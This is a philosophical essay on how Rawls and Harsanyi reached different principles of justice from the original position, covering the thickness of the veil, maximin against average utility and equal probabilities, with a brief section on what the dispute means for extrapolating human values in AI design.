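# The Rawls–Harsanyi dispute over the original position, and what it shows about extrapolating human values with AI

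## What is the original position, and why did Rawls and Harsanyi get different answers from it?

The original position is a thought experiment in which someone chooses how a society should work without knowing their own place in it, including whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not, healthy or ill. The philosopher John Rawls named the idea and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but the economist John Harsanyi had published a version of it in 1953. Rawls concluded that people in this position would first secure equal basic liberties, then fair opportunities, and then allow only inequalities that benefit the people at the bottom. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose whatever arrangement gives the highest average utility, where utility measures how well things go for a person, judged by that person's own preferences.

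These rival theories of justice came from what looks like the same thought experiment. They differ mostly because Rawls and Harsanyi described the choice differently. A hypothetical choice has no result until someone says who chooses, what the choosers know, how they choose, from which options and with what commitment. Here, "specification" means that full description, and "verdict" means what the choosers then pick. The two men's specifications differed above all in what the choosers know, whether they may use probabilities and how they treat risk.

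### Impartiality as ignorance

Philosophers had long tied moral judgment to an impartial point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* starts this history with David Hume's "judicious spectator", a person who steps back in imagination from his own interests and considers how an action affects everybody. Adam Smith's impartial spectator and Kant's categorical imperative are related ideas.

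Being impartial broadly means disregarding whatever has no bearing on the case. Harsanyi treated disregarding a fact as the same as not knowing it, and Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies this as the step that turned the tradition into something one can calculate with. A teacher who knows which essay is her son's has to try to set the relationship aside when marking it, but she doesn't have to try if the essays are unsigned.

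The chooser needs no goodwill, because even an entirely selfish person would consider everybody's prospects if she might turn out to be anybody. The fairness comes from the veil of ignorance, Rawls's name for the rule that keeps certain facts from the choosers. A thin veil hides only who one is, while a thick veil also hides the chances of ending up in each place and the facts about the particular society. Either veil turns a question in ethics into one about rational choice under uncertainty, for which economists had developed a new theory in the 1940s.

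### From Vickrey's paragraph to Harsanyi's review

The economist William Vickrey described the idea first, in one informal paragraph of a 1945 article on measuring utility. He imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, knowing they would have an equal chance of being any of its members. Vickrey did not develop the idea in detail, and Harsanyi later said he had arrived at it independently, as Daskal notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015).

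Harsanyi first stated his argument from not knowing one's place in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), in two pages without symbols. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes him as working against the trend in a field whose formal models left uncertainty out. Two years later, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he briefly restated the argument and added a separate one that needs no veil of ignorance. The new argument assumes that every individual has consistent preferences among gambles, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi argued that society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Commentators call this the aggregation theorem. His dispute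 with Rawls is over the earlier argument, which is called the impartial observer theorem.

In the short version of *Justice as Fairness* (1957) and the fuller 1958 article of the same title, Rawls set out to show that fairness is the basic idea in justice and that classical utilitarianism cannot account for it. Harsanyi used ignorance of one's place to give utilitarianism a foundation, whereas Rawls used it to replace utilitarianism with a theory in the social-contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant.

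*A Theory of Justice* followed in 1971. Harsanyi finished a long critical review, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, in May 1973, but it wasn't published until June 1975. Rawls had already replied to some of it in a May 1974 paper, so Harsanyi added a postscript answering him. Harsanyi also wrote in the review that the original position had played an essential role in his own analysis, though not under that name, before Rawls first used it in 1957. He kept criticizing Rawls, and his last criticism appeared after his death, in a 2008 volume honoring them both.

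### Rawls's principles and the maximin rule

Rawls's choosers are parties to an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they know general facts of psychology, economics and other sciences, but not their own characteristics, their idea of a good life or their society's historical circumstances. They receive a list of the main conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy and must agree on one to govern their institutions permanently. Rawls argues that they would agree on two principles.

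Rawls amended the principles in the course of *A Theory of Justice*. In the final version in the book, which Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2015) reproduces, the first principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together, including the vote, freedom of speech and liberty of conscience. Rawls reworded this principle again in later work but kept its priority over the second. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, within limits that depend on the savings each generation owes the next. The condition about the least advantaged is the difference principle.

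Rawls's order of priority is lexical, meaning that each demand applies only once those before it are met. Liberty comes first, fair opportunity next and the difference principle last. Raising the income of the poor cannot justify cutting anyone's right to vote, because a restriction of liberty has to serve liberty, for instance by strengthening the whole system of liberties that everybody shares. People who sum Rawls up as "help the worst off" are therefore describing only the difference principle and leaving out the two demands that take priority over it.

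Rawls ranks people from best to worst off by their share of what he calls primary goods, not by their happiness. *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008) lists these goods as rights and liberties, power and opportunities, self-respect, and income and wealth. He avoids comparing how successful people's lives are, because institutions that did so would have to judge what makes a life good.

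The usual explanation for why a self-interested chooser would settle on the difference principle is that they follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi illustrates the rule with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, where you live; the other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there. Dying in a plane crash is worse than being bored and badly paid, so a follower of maximin stays in New York, however unlikely the crash.

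Behind the veil, someone who follows the maximin rule judges each society only by its worst-off position, as if certain to end up there, and so ranks societies as the difference principle does. Harsanyi thought the example of the job offers was enough to discredit the rule. Rawls never recommended the rule for ordinary life, and held only that special features of the original position make it reasonable there.

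### Harsanyi's observer and average utility

Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. In his example, a man says he prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich under capitalism and would be a minor official at best under socialism. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. The man would express a moral preference if he chose between the two systems on the assumption that he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society. This is the equiprobability assumption. Real people usually have a fair idea of where they would end up, but Harsanyi still counts their preference as moral if they make a serious effort to choose as though they did not know.

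The chooser then maximizes expected utility. For each option, he multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest sum. Suppose the dull job has a utility of 10, the excellent job 100 and death minus one million, and the risk of a crash is one in a million. The New York job then has an expected utility of 10 and the Chicago job about 99, so he takes the Chicago job.

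From here to average utility is one line of algebra. Write U₁ for the utility of being person 1 in a given society, U₂ for that of being person 2, and so on. The chooser's expected utility from that society is

(1/n) × U₁ + (1/n) × U₂ + … + (1/n) × Uₙ = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

and the right-hand side is simply the mean utility of its members. A chooser who wants the best gamble for himself will therefore pick the society with the highest average. The mathematics is trivial, which means that anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to quarrel with the equal chances, with the rule of expected utility or with the numbers that go into it.

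After the 1930s, many economists held that utility numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences. Fleurbaey and colleagues use a small example to show why adding them up would then be meaningless. Antoinette prefers x to y, and Bernard prefers y to x. If Antoinette's utilities are 2 for x and 0 for y, and Bernard's are 1 for x and 2 for y, then x has the higher total, 3 to 2. But if only the order matters, Bernard's 2 could equally be 5, which gives y the higher total, 5 to 3, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

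John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had suggested a way to learn more from a person's choices than the order in which they rank outcomes. They showed that if someone's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes, called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Harsanyi's example is a man who pays 5 dollars for one chance in a thousand of winning 1,000 dollars. The ticket returns 1 dollar on average, so in money it is a bad bet. Harsanyi infers from the purchase that 1,000 dollars has at least a thousand times as much utility for this man as 5 dollars. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a gain that is twice as large as another on one version of the scale is twice as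 large on all of them.

It is disputed whether these numbers measure how much things matter to people or partly just their taste for gambling. Even if Harsanyi is right about that, vNM utility compares gains only within a single person's life, so it does not settle whether Antoinette gains more than Bernard loses. In Harsanyi's model the observer supplies that comparison, because he has to rank being Antoinette in one society against being Bernard in another, using their tastes and not his own. Harsanyi remarks that to judge whether a diet heavy in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, one has to ask whether the students like fish. Vickrey's chooser had kept his own preferences and was unsure only of his income. Mongin doubts that Vickrey's version is impartial enough to support a moral judgment, and I think most readers of the two versions would agree that Harsanyi's is deeper, though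 it requires much more imagination from the observer.

### Three societies

This example compares three societies, each with three classes of equal size. All three societies offer equally good liberties and opportunities, so only Rawls's difference principle remains to be applied. Income stands in for Rawls's primary goods and, for now, for Harsanyi's utility, assuming each extra unit of income is worth the same to rich and poor.

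| Society | Lowest class | Middle class | Highest class | Worst income | Mean income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 48 | 4 | 24 |

A chooser who follows maximin compares the lowest income in each society (12, 10 and 4) and picks A. A chooser who has an equal chance of occupying each place and goes by expected income compares the averages for the same societies (12, 20 and 24) and picks C.

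Maximin selects A because the lowest class has a higher income in A than in B or C, not because A is equal. If the lowest class in B had 13 instead of 10, maximin would select B despite its large inequalities. Someone who follows maximin and chooses A over B gives up 8 for the middle class and 18 for the highest to spare the lowest class a loss of 2. Someone who chooses C over B accepts a loss of 6 for the lowest class in exchange for a gain of 18 for the highest, with no change for the middle class.

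B wins under neither rule, but someone who would give up part of the average for safety, though not all of it, might reasonably choose it. This position is possible because Rawls and Harsanyi disagree on more than one point. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres, 2021) connects Harsanyi with Laplace's principle, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another, and Rawls with maximin. Since Laplace's principle is about what to believe and maximin is about how to act, one can accept the equal chances and still refuse to rank societies by the mean. Rawls rejects both the equal chances and the ranking by mean. His parties could not even work out the last column of the table, because behind his thick veil they do not know how many people are in each class.

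### Hypothetical choices in the design of AI

Some proposals for advanced AI also rest on a hypothetical choice. Value extrapolation means working out what people would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer thought, so that an AI can act on it. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, the AI would first act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Before a machine can extrapolate values, somebody has to specify whose wishes count, what the improved people know and how to reach one decision when they disagree.

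The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to the utility function of a future AI, and advises designers to distrust the intuition that the function needs an extra term for equality. That advice depends on the theorem's assumptions about rational choice under risk. A designer who shared Rawls's doubts about those assumptions could start from the same human preferences and build an AI that ranks A above C.

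## What may the choosers know, and may they use probabilities?

Rawls hides far more from his choosers than Harsanyi does. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says they do not know their class or social status, or how strong, intelligent or talented they are. They don't know what they want out of life, or whether they are cautious or fond of risk by temperament. They also don't know which generation they belong to, how rich their society is, how it is governed or what level of culture it has reached. He hides their generation because justice covers how much each generation should save for the next and how much of the natural world it should leave.

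The choosers keep their general knowledge of how people and societies work. They need psychology, for instance, to judge whether people brought up under a given conception of justice would come to support it. They know almost nothing about their own society except that it is in what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice, meaning that goods are moderately scarce and people's aims conflict. To defend the priority of liberty, Rawls also lets them know that conditions in their society allow equal liberties to be effective.

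Harsanyi's chooser knows everything except which person he will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Hume's and Smith's spectators, who have complete information about everybody's desires and circumstances. He can fill in the whole table for societies A, B and C, including the mean incomes, and he could add the number of people in each class and each person's tastes. Rawls therefore has to explain why his own choosers should know so much less.

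### Reasons for the thick veil

People who know their own situation can use it to bargain. Rawls illustrates this with a case from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 tried to use game theory to work out fair shares. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather have both of them playing at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise of both. Matthew therefore loses less if they fail to agree, which he can use as a threat, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks this is clearly wrong, because Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less.

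Behind the thick veil nobody can threaten to hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. The choosers also have the same information and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls says we can therefore treat their agreement as the choice of one person selected at random. The veil makes unanimity possible, whereas he thinks people who knew everything about themselves could all agree on only a few obvious cases.

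Rawls admits that the veil of ignorance fails in one case. The choosers do not know when they live, but they know that they are contemporaries, so they could all agree to save nothing for later generations. Hiding more information from them would not help, so he changes what they care about and further constrains which principles they may choose.

Rawls's other reason is fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares his choosers with Locke's, who agree to form a government while knowing their own sex, race and wealth. Women and propertyless men might rationally give up their equal political rights for the benefits of government, leaving a small class of propertied men in power. So an agreement can be rational for everyone who makes it and still preserve the inequalities they started with.

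However, a thin veil would prevent all of this too, because Matthew could not exploit his tolerance for noise if he had no idea whether he was Matthew or Luke. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected in *Rawls' theory of justice-I* (1973) that hiding people's identities is enough to make them impartial, so Rawls needs a separate justification for hiding anything more. Derek Parfit later made the same objection. He called Harsanyi's version the Equal Chance Formula and Rawls's the No Knowledge Formula, and denied that Rawls's better expresses the conditions that people widely think reasonable for such a choice. Some critics also suspect that Rawls thickened the veil to keep the choosers from picking average utility.

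The best reply to Hare is that Rawls wanted more than impartiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a chooser behind the thin veil takes people's desires as they are, even if unjust institutions produced them. Suppose a segregated society has brought up most of its members to dislike living near a minority. A chooser who might turn out to be any of them has to count those dislikes without discounting them, in proportion to how many people share them. He is impartial, but the prejudice still shapes the principles he chooses. Rawls's choosers avoid this because they don't know anyone's desires and compare only shares of primary goods.

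A utilitarian can answer by excluding hostile preferences, as Harsanyi did in later work. But he then needs a standard for deciding which preferences to exclude, and ignorance of one's identity doesn't provide that standard. So there is a good reason to hide people's desires from the choosers. The case for hiding how many people are rich and how many are poor is less clear, and Harsanyi's calculation needs those numbers too.

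### Where the evidence runs out

Rawls himself reconstructs the argument for average utility, starting from a version by Vickrey. Someone is choosing which of several societies to join. At first he knows his own abilities and how each society works, so he can predict fairly well how he would do in each and does not need probabilities. Rawls then supposes that he is unsure how far his talents will take him. He can still estimate his chance of reaching each position from what he knows about himself and the society.

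Next Rawls takes away all the newcomer's knowledge of his own abilities, and finally of everybody's preferences and the structure of the societies. The newcomer can still calculate by assuming that he has an equal chance of being anyone, and the society with the highest average utility then looks best to him. But the probabilities he uses no longer come from anything he knows. Rawls objects that the newcomer goes on calculating "as if information had not run out".

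The newcomer relies on Laplace's rule of equal probabilities, also called the principle of insufficient reason. Rawls illustrates it with two urns that hold different proportions of black and red balls. You don't know which urn you have, so under Laplace's rule you start by giving each a probability of one half. You revise that figure as you draw balls, so a bad starting guess does less and less harm. Rawls's choosers can't revise theirs, because they settle the principles permanently before they learn anything about their society. Their choice would therefore rest entirely on the starting guess.

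As Harsanyi reads him, Rawls accepts that equal probabilities are the reasonable ones to use in complete ignorance, if one uses any at all. Rawls objects to basing such an important choice on probabilities that no particular facts support. He would accept indirect evidence about which outcomes a society tends to produce, even if it isn't statistical. He says he is assuming this requirement for factual support to complete his description of the choosers, so he has not derived it from a theory of probability.

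Rawls does consider one way of giving the equal chances a factual basis. The economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept utility as the standard for public policy, since over many decisions each person's gains and losses would roughly even out. This could work for a long run of small, independent decisions whose benefits fall on different people at random. Rawls replies that decisions about the basic shape of a society are not like that. If a country removes its tariffs on imported food to make food cheaper for industrial workers, landowners may be worse off for good. Most people stay near the position they are born into and do not live long enough for their luck to average out.

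Rawls also has his choosers consider how they would justify their choice to their descendants. We are more reluctant to take large risks for other people than for ourselves, and we want to be able to show that we had good grounds. If a chooser picked C and his grandchild ended up in its lowest class, with an income of 4 instead of the 12 that A would have provided, he could say only that all the places had seemed equally likely because he knew nothing about any of them.

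Harsanyi thinks the descendants should complain about Rawls instead. If an ancestor had voted to give the worst-off person undue priority, anyone else might have lost a life-saving drug or a university education. A grandchild in the highest class of A has 12 and would have had 30 in B, but the ancestor turned B down to keep somebody else from dropping from 12 to 10. I don't think imagining the descendants helps either side much, because somebody has a grievance in both A and C. We still have to decide whether losing 2 at the bottom is worse than missing out on 18 at the top, which is what Rawls and Harsanyi already disagreed about.

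### The election bet

Harsanyi's more ambitious reply is that nobody can avoid using probabilities. He imagines offering you a choice between two free bets on an election. One pays 100 dollars if candidate X wins, and the other pays 100 dollars if X does not win. Refusing both would be silly, since a chance of 100 dollars is better than no chance. Harsanyi infers from either choice that you have implicitly put a probability on X winning, which is at least one half if you bet on X and at most one half if you bet against X.

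Bayesian decision theory supplies the mathematics behind the example. It treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, which the person can hold without statistical evidence. Bayesians proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. Harsanyi cites two of these conditions. The first is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The second is that a chance at a better prize is worth more than an equal chance at a worse one. He says the remaining conditions are more technical but just as compelling.

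The bet alone proves much less than this. Someone with no opinion about X also has to pick one of the bets, and might pick whichever Harsanyi mentioned first. We need to see more than one choice to learn whether a person has a probability in mind.

Suppose Harsanyi adds a bet that pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. You know nothing about the candidates, so you prefer the coin, whose odds you know, to either of the election bets. If you were using a probability for X, preferring the coin to a bet on X would mean you thought X had less than an even chance of winning, and preferring it to a bet against X would mean you thought X had less than an even chance of losing. These two chances must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half, so no probability for X fits your choices. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities themselves are unknown.

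Harsanyi would call these choices irrational because they break one of the technical conditions. He may be right, but then his case depends on whether we should accept that condition, and the original bet doesn't show that we should.

Harsanyi similarly claims that someone who follows maximin may never think about probabilities, but acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one or nearly one. He adds that nothing could rationally justify being so sure of ending up at the bottom.

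This accurately describes the choice between A, B and C, since a chooser who was certain to be in the lowest class would also pick A. But the description fails when "the lowest class" refers to different people in different societies.

Take a society whose only members are Antoinette and Bernard, and let income again stand in for utility. There are three possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Antoinette | Bernard |
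|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 | 12 |
| Bernard ahead | 10 | 30 |
| Antoinette ahead | 30 | 10 |

Maximin favors the equal arrangement over both of the others. A chooser who went by expected income would prefer it to the arrangement with Bernard ahead only if the chance of being Antoinette were above 90 percent, and to the arrangement with Antoinette ahead only if that chance were below 10 percent. No single probability meets both conditions. To act as if the worst place were certain, a follower of maximin would have to expect to be Antoinette when Bernard is ahead and Bernard when Antoinette is ahead, as if an enemy assigned the places after seeing the choice. Rawls says that his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy assigns the places, but he adds that his choosers do not believe in such an enemy and should not reason from false premises.

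A more natural interpretation is that such a person sees no basis for picking one set of chances, so they keep all of them open and judge each society by the chances that make it look worst. For C, the worst assumption is that the chooser is certain to land in the lowest class, which gives 4. The same method gives 10 for B, and 12 for A whatever the chances are. This ranks the societies exactly as maximin does, but the chooser need not believe that the lowest place is likely. So someone can follow maximin because they refuse to settle on any probabilities, and Harsanyi is wrong to think they must be assuming that disaster is likely. Maximin might still be far too cautious, since there are other ways to decide when the probabilities are unknown.

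### Equal chances as equal weight

Harsanyi gave another defense of the equiprobability assumption in the tenth footnote of his review. He says the assumption is obviously an application of the principle of indifference (another name for the principle of insufficient reason), but that one may also regard it as a "purely moral principle" that we must give everyone's interests the same weight from the start.

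The footnote makes a big difference because Rawls can fairly ask what evidence supports 1/n if it is a chooser's estimate of the chance of being Antoinette, but not if it is the weight that morality gives to her interests. Asking for evidence for that weight would make no more sense than asking for evidence that each citizen has one vote.

This protection weakens the appeal of the original position, which was that even a selfish chooser would consider everybody. On the moral reading, the chooser considers everybody because Harsanyi requires it.

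Treating people equally leads to average utility only if one also assumes that equal treatment means adding up people's utilities with the same weight on each. Maximin treats people equally too, in the sense that its ranking of the arrangements stays the same if Antoinette and Bernard exchange places. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, credits Mongin with arguing, in effect, that a choice can treat everybody equally even if the chooser's subjective probabilities are unequal.

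If the assumption of equal chances is a moral principle, Rawls and Harsanyi may have been arguing about morality in the vocabulary of decision theory. Moehler (2018) takes this view in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*. He thinks commentators often mistake a conflict between moral ideals for a technical disagreement about choice under uncertainty. On his account, Rawls excludes probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal chances to model impersonality.

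Impartiality and impersonality can lead to different choices between B and C. In a move from B to C, the lowest class loses 6 and the highest class gains 18. From an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter that different people bear the loss and receive the gain, so the move is worth making. An impartial judge also takes nobody's side, but may still ask how the move can be justified to the person who loses 6 and gets nothing back. This is why Rawls objects that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, because they balance one person's losses against another's gains as if both happened within a single life.

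Moehler concludes that neither man wins outright, since each setup supports its principles only for people who already accept the ideal behind it. This explains well why Rawls was willing to assume that his choosers distrust probabilities that lack evidence, and why Harsanyi could fall back on giving everyone's interests equal weight. The technical arguments still matter, because Harsanyi claimed that maximin leads to absurd decisions even in private life, where justice is not at issue. If he is right, maximin is a poor way to represent anyone's moral ideal.

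### An equal chance of being whom?

So far the three classes in each society have been the same size, so an equal chance of being in each class has been the same as an equal chance of being each person. Real societies are rarely like that. Suppose that 60 percent of the people in C are in the lowest class, 30 percent in the middle class and only 10 percent in the highest. The incomes are still 4, 20 and 48. For a chooser with an equal chance of being each person, the expected income is now

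0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 48 = 2.4 + 6 + 4.8 = 13.2

where it used to be 24. B still has equal classes and a mean of 20, so B beats C. B would win even if its own classes were divided in the same proportions as C's, because its mean would then be 15. As long as B's mean stays at 20, C can beat it only if C's highest class has more than four-sevenths as many people as its lowest.

Someone who gave each class an equal chance would still value C at 24 and choose it, even though six in ten people would have an income of 4. A follower of maximin would still choose A, whose lowest income, 12, is the highest of the options.

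The principle of insufficient reason does not determine which of these calculations is right, because it tells the chooser to give each possibility an equal chance but not what to count as a possibility. A chooser who doesn't know the sizes of the classes might naturally give each class an equal chance, but then the result depends on how we describe the society. If we split C's lowest class into farm workers and factory workers, each with an income of 4, the average across C's four classes is 19. B's average is still 20, so B now ranks above C, even though nobody's income has changed. Giving every person an equal chance avoids this problem, because redrawing class boundaries doesn't change the number of people. But to compare B with C in this way, the chooser must know how many people are in each class, which Rawls's thick veil hides.

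Harsanyi himself used both versions. Weithman quotes a 1982 passage in which the chooser has a 1/n chance of occupying each social position, and a 1992 passage in which he might be any individual, with that individual's utility function. The difference hardly matters if we rank people by utility, because probably no two people have exactly the same level, so there are as many positions as people. But Rawls ranks people by primary goods, and then the difference matters a great deal, because thousands of people may have the same rights and income and so share one position.

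Weithman uses this point against the philosopher Lara Buchak, who has proposed a compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi. Her choosers have an equal chance of being each person but give extra weight to the worse outcomes, so they care most about the people at the bottom without ignoring everybody else. They must know which classes would exist under every principle on the list and how many people would be in each, whereas a chooser who follows maximin needs to know only how the lowest class would do under each principle.

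Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. The number of people in each class depends on the principles and on how a government carries them out, since a country with steep taxes will have different classes from one with light taxes and few regulations. To predict the outcome of maximizing average utility, the choosers would have to know what wages would attract enough doctors, teachers and firefighters. Those wages depend on how much people value leisure and how much they envy their neighbors, among other things. Even perfect labor markets need not settle at the wages that produce the most utility.

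Buchak had already replied to this kind of worry in a 2023 article, which Weithman quotes. She imagines that we discover a general law of human behavior under which a certain arrangement always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of the other two. She sees no reason to hide such a law from the choosers. We hide people's own race or wealth from them because knowing it would tempt them to favor themselves, but knowing the sizes of the classes would not. If the sizes don't matter morally, the choosers can use a decision rule that doesn't depend on them.

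Buchak is right that knowing the class sizes would not bias anyone, which is a more specific form of Hare's objection. Weithman accepts this, but he answers that any law about class sizes would hold only under certain conditions, because a society's technology, natural resources, public services and culture all affect how many people end up in each class. Choosers who knew the sizes would therefore be relying on facts about a particular society, and their decision would have the form "if you belong to this society, choose this principle". Some of those facts may be unjust, for example if employers have too much power over wages. Weithman argues that principles chosen by taking such facts for granted cannot be used to criticize them.

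This is the best reason I have found for hiding the size of the classes, because unlike the appeal to impartiality, it doesn't support a thin veil equally well. Its force depends on what the choice is for. Rawls wants first principles for judging a society's basic institutions, so it would be odd to let the effects of those institutions shape the choice. Weithman allows that choosers may well need facts about their own society when deciding how to distribute scarce medical resources or share the costs of slowing climate change.

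He may still be asking for more information than Harsanyi's chooser needs. If you accept that you will have an equal chance of being each person in whatever society exists, you can work out in advance that the average utility principle will always select the option with the highest expected utility for you. You can therefore adopt the principle without knowing the sizes of the classes, which you need only when you apply it to B and C. This answer is harder for Buchak to use, because for choosers who give extra weight to bad outcomes, making the best choice in each possible society does not always produce the best overall plan. Rawls would also reject Harsanyi's use of it, because it still assumes an equal chance of being each person, and the choosers have no evidence for that.

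## Is it rational to choose by the worst outcome?

Even if Rawls's choosers have no probabilities, maximin is only one of several rules they could use. Rawls agreed that it is usually a bad one, but in *A Theory of Justice* he gives three conditions that together make it suitable. Chung (2022) lists them in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*. The choosers must have no sound basis for estimating probabilities. They must care little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. And the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept.

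A hiker who reaches a mountain hut in thick fog is in roughly this situation. The hut is warm and dry. There may be a nicer one farther on, but she doesn't know how likely she is to find it, and if she loses the path she may die of cold. It would not be overcautious to stay. If she knew the odds were good, or the hut had no roof, or she risked only a wet evening, she might sensibly walk on.

### Does the original position meet the conditions?

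Rawls builds the first condition into the original position, since his thick veil hides the chances. Gustafsson (2018) points out in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice* leaves the choosers with only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods, and the 1999 revision removes even that.

The second condition is harder to reconcile with the veil, because choosers who don't know what they want out of life can't know that they would have little use for more than the minimum. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), a late reworking of his theory, Rawls gives them a utility function on which each extra unit of primary goods adds less than the one before. According to Chung, Rawls bases this function on the needs of citizens as his theory conceives of them, not on anyone's actual preferences, which means he builds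 in the second condition too.

Suppose each unit of income up to 12 is worth 1, and each unit above 12 is worth a smaller amount, k. The values for the three classes add up to 36 in A, 34 + 26k in B and 28 + 44k in C. Someone who maximizes expected utility and has an equal chance of being in each class will then prefer A to B only if k is less than 1/13, meaning that they value a unit of income above 12 less than a thirteenth as much as a unit up to 12.

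This chooser therefore picks A only if income above 12 is nearly worthless to him, and in that case he picks it without using maximin. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same choice.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the other options on the list. Rawls thinks that the average utility principle could justify serious restrictions of some people's liberty, if not outright slavery, when others benefit enough. A chooser who might be one of those people has good reason to avoid that risk. But everyone in A, B and C has the same liberties. An income of 4 may be intolerable, but if 12 is satisfactory, 10 can hardly be intolerable.

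A chooser could therefore accept Rawls's demands about liberty and opportunity, insist that nobody's income fall below 10, and choose the highest average among the societies that remain. This mixed principle selects B. The three conditions provide no argument against it, because it permits no intolerable outcomes. The conditions support equal liberties and a decent minimum much better than they support the difference principle.

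### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi uses examples against both maximin as a rule of choice and the difference principle as a rule of justice. The New York and Chicago jobs example concerns only the rule of choice, since the traveler is choosing only for herself. Rawls can explain why maximin fails here. The traveler can estimate the risk of a crash, and she cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, but people have some idea of the odds in these cases too. Gustafsson notes that Rawls himself thought it irrational to use maximin when the probabilities are known.

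Harsanyi objects mainly to letting an outcome settle a decision no matter how unlikely it is. Rawls avoids this problem when the choosers know all the probabilities, but not when they know only a little about them. Suppose they learn that the lowest class in C contains fewer than one person in a million, and nothing else about the chances. They still don't know their probability of ending up in each place, but it would be strange to keep judging C by its lowest class alone.

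Harsanyi's second example targets the difference principle, since nobody in it is choosing under uncertainty. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would have the doctor treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas common sense favors treating the patient who would recover.

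Harsanyi may have misapplied the difference principle. If whoever goes without the drug dies, the worst-off person ends up dead either way. In a footnote, Harsanyi describes a lexical version of the principle, which compares the second-worst-off people when the worst-off do equally well. Here the second-worst-off person is whoever gets the drug. The otherwise healthy patient would recover, while the cancer patient would live only a few months longer, so the healthy patient should get it. Harsanyi's answer, that the cancer patient should get the drug, follows only if that patient is worse off for some further reason, such as years of illness.

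The example of the mathematics student is a stronger objection to the difference principle. Two people have their material needs met, and their society has some resources left over that it cannot divide between them. It can teach higher mathematics to one, who has exceptional talent and an all-consuming interest in the subject, or train the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. There is no tie this time, because the disabled person is worse off whatever the society does. Since the training helps him slightly, the difference principle requires it.

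Harsanyi then gives an example in which other people lose more. A society could very slightly improve one disabled person's condition with an extremely expensive treatment, but to pay for it, the society would have to deny higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many students lose their education or how badly they want it. This objection would stand even if nobody had used maximin to argue for the principle.

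Rawls defends this kind of priority with Kant's rule that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On his view, giving the resources to the student because she would benefit more would treat the disabled person as a means. Harsanyi replies that treating someone as a means normally involves using their body or abilities, and that nobody uses the disabled person by denying him resources to which he had no prior right. He adds that if turning down a small claim in favor of a large one wrongs the person who made it, turning down a large claim in favor of a small one must be an even greater wrong. Harsanyi has the stronger argument. Rawls objects to letting one person's gain make up for another's loss, and "means" is the wrong word for that.

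### Institutions and single cases

Rawls (1974) answered in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the difference principle is "a macro not a micro principle", and that he had never meant it for small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students.

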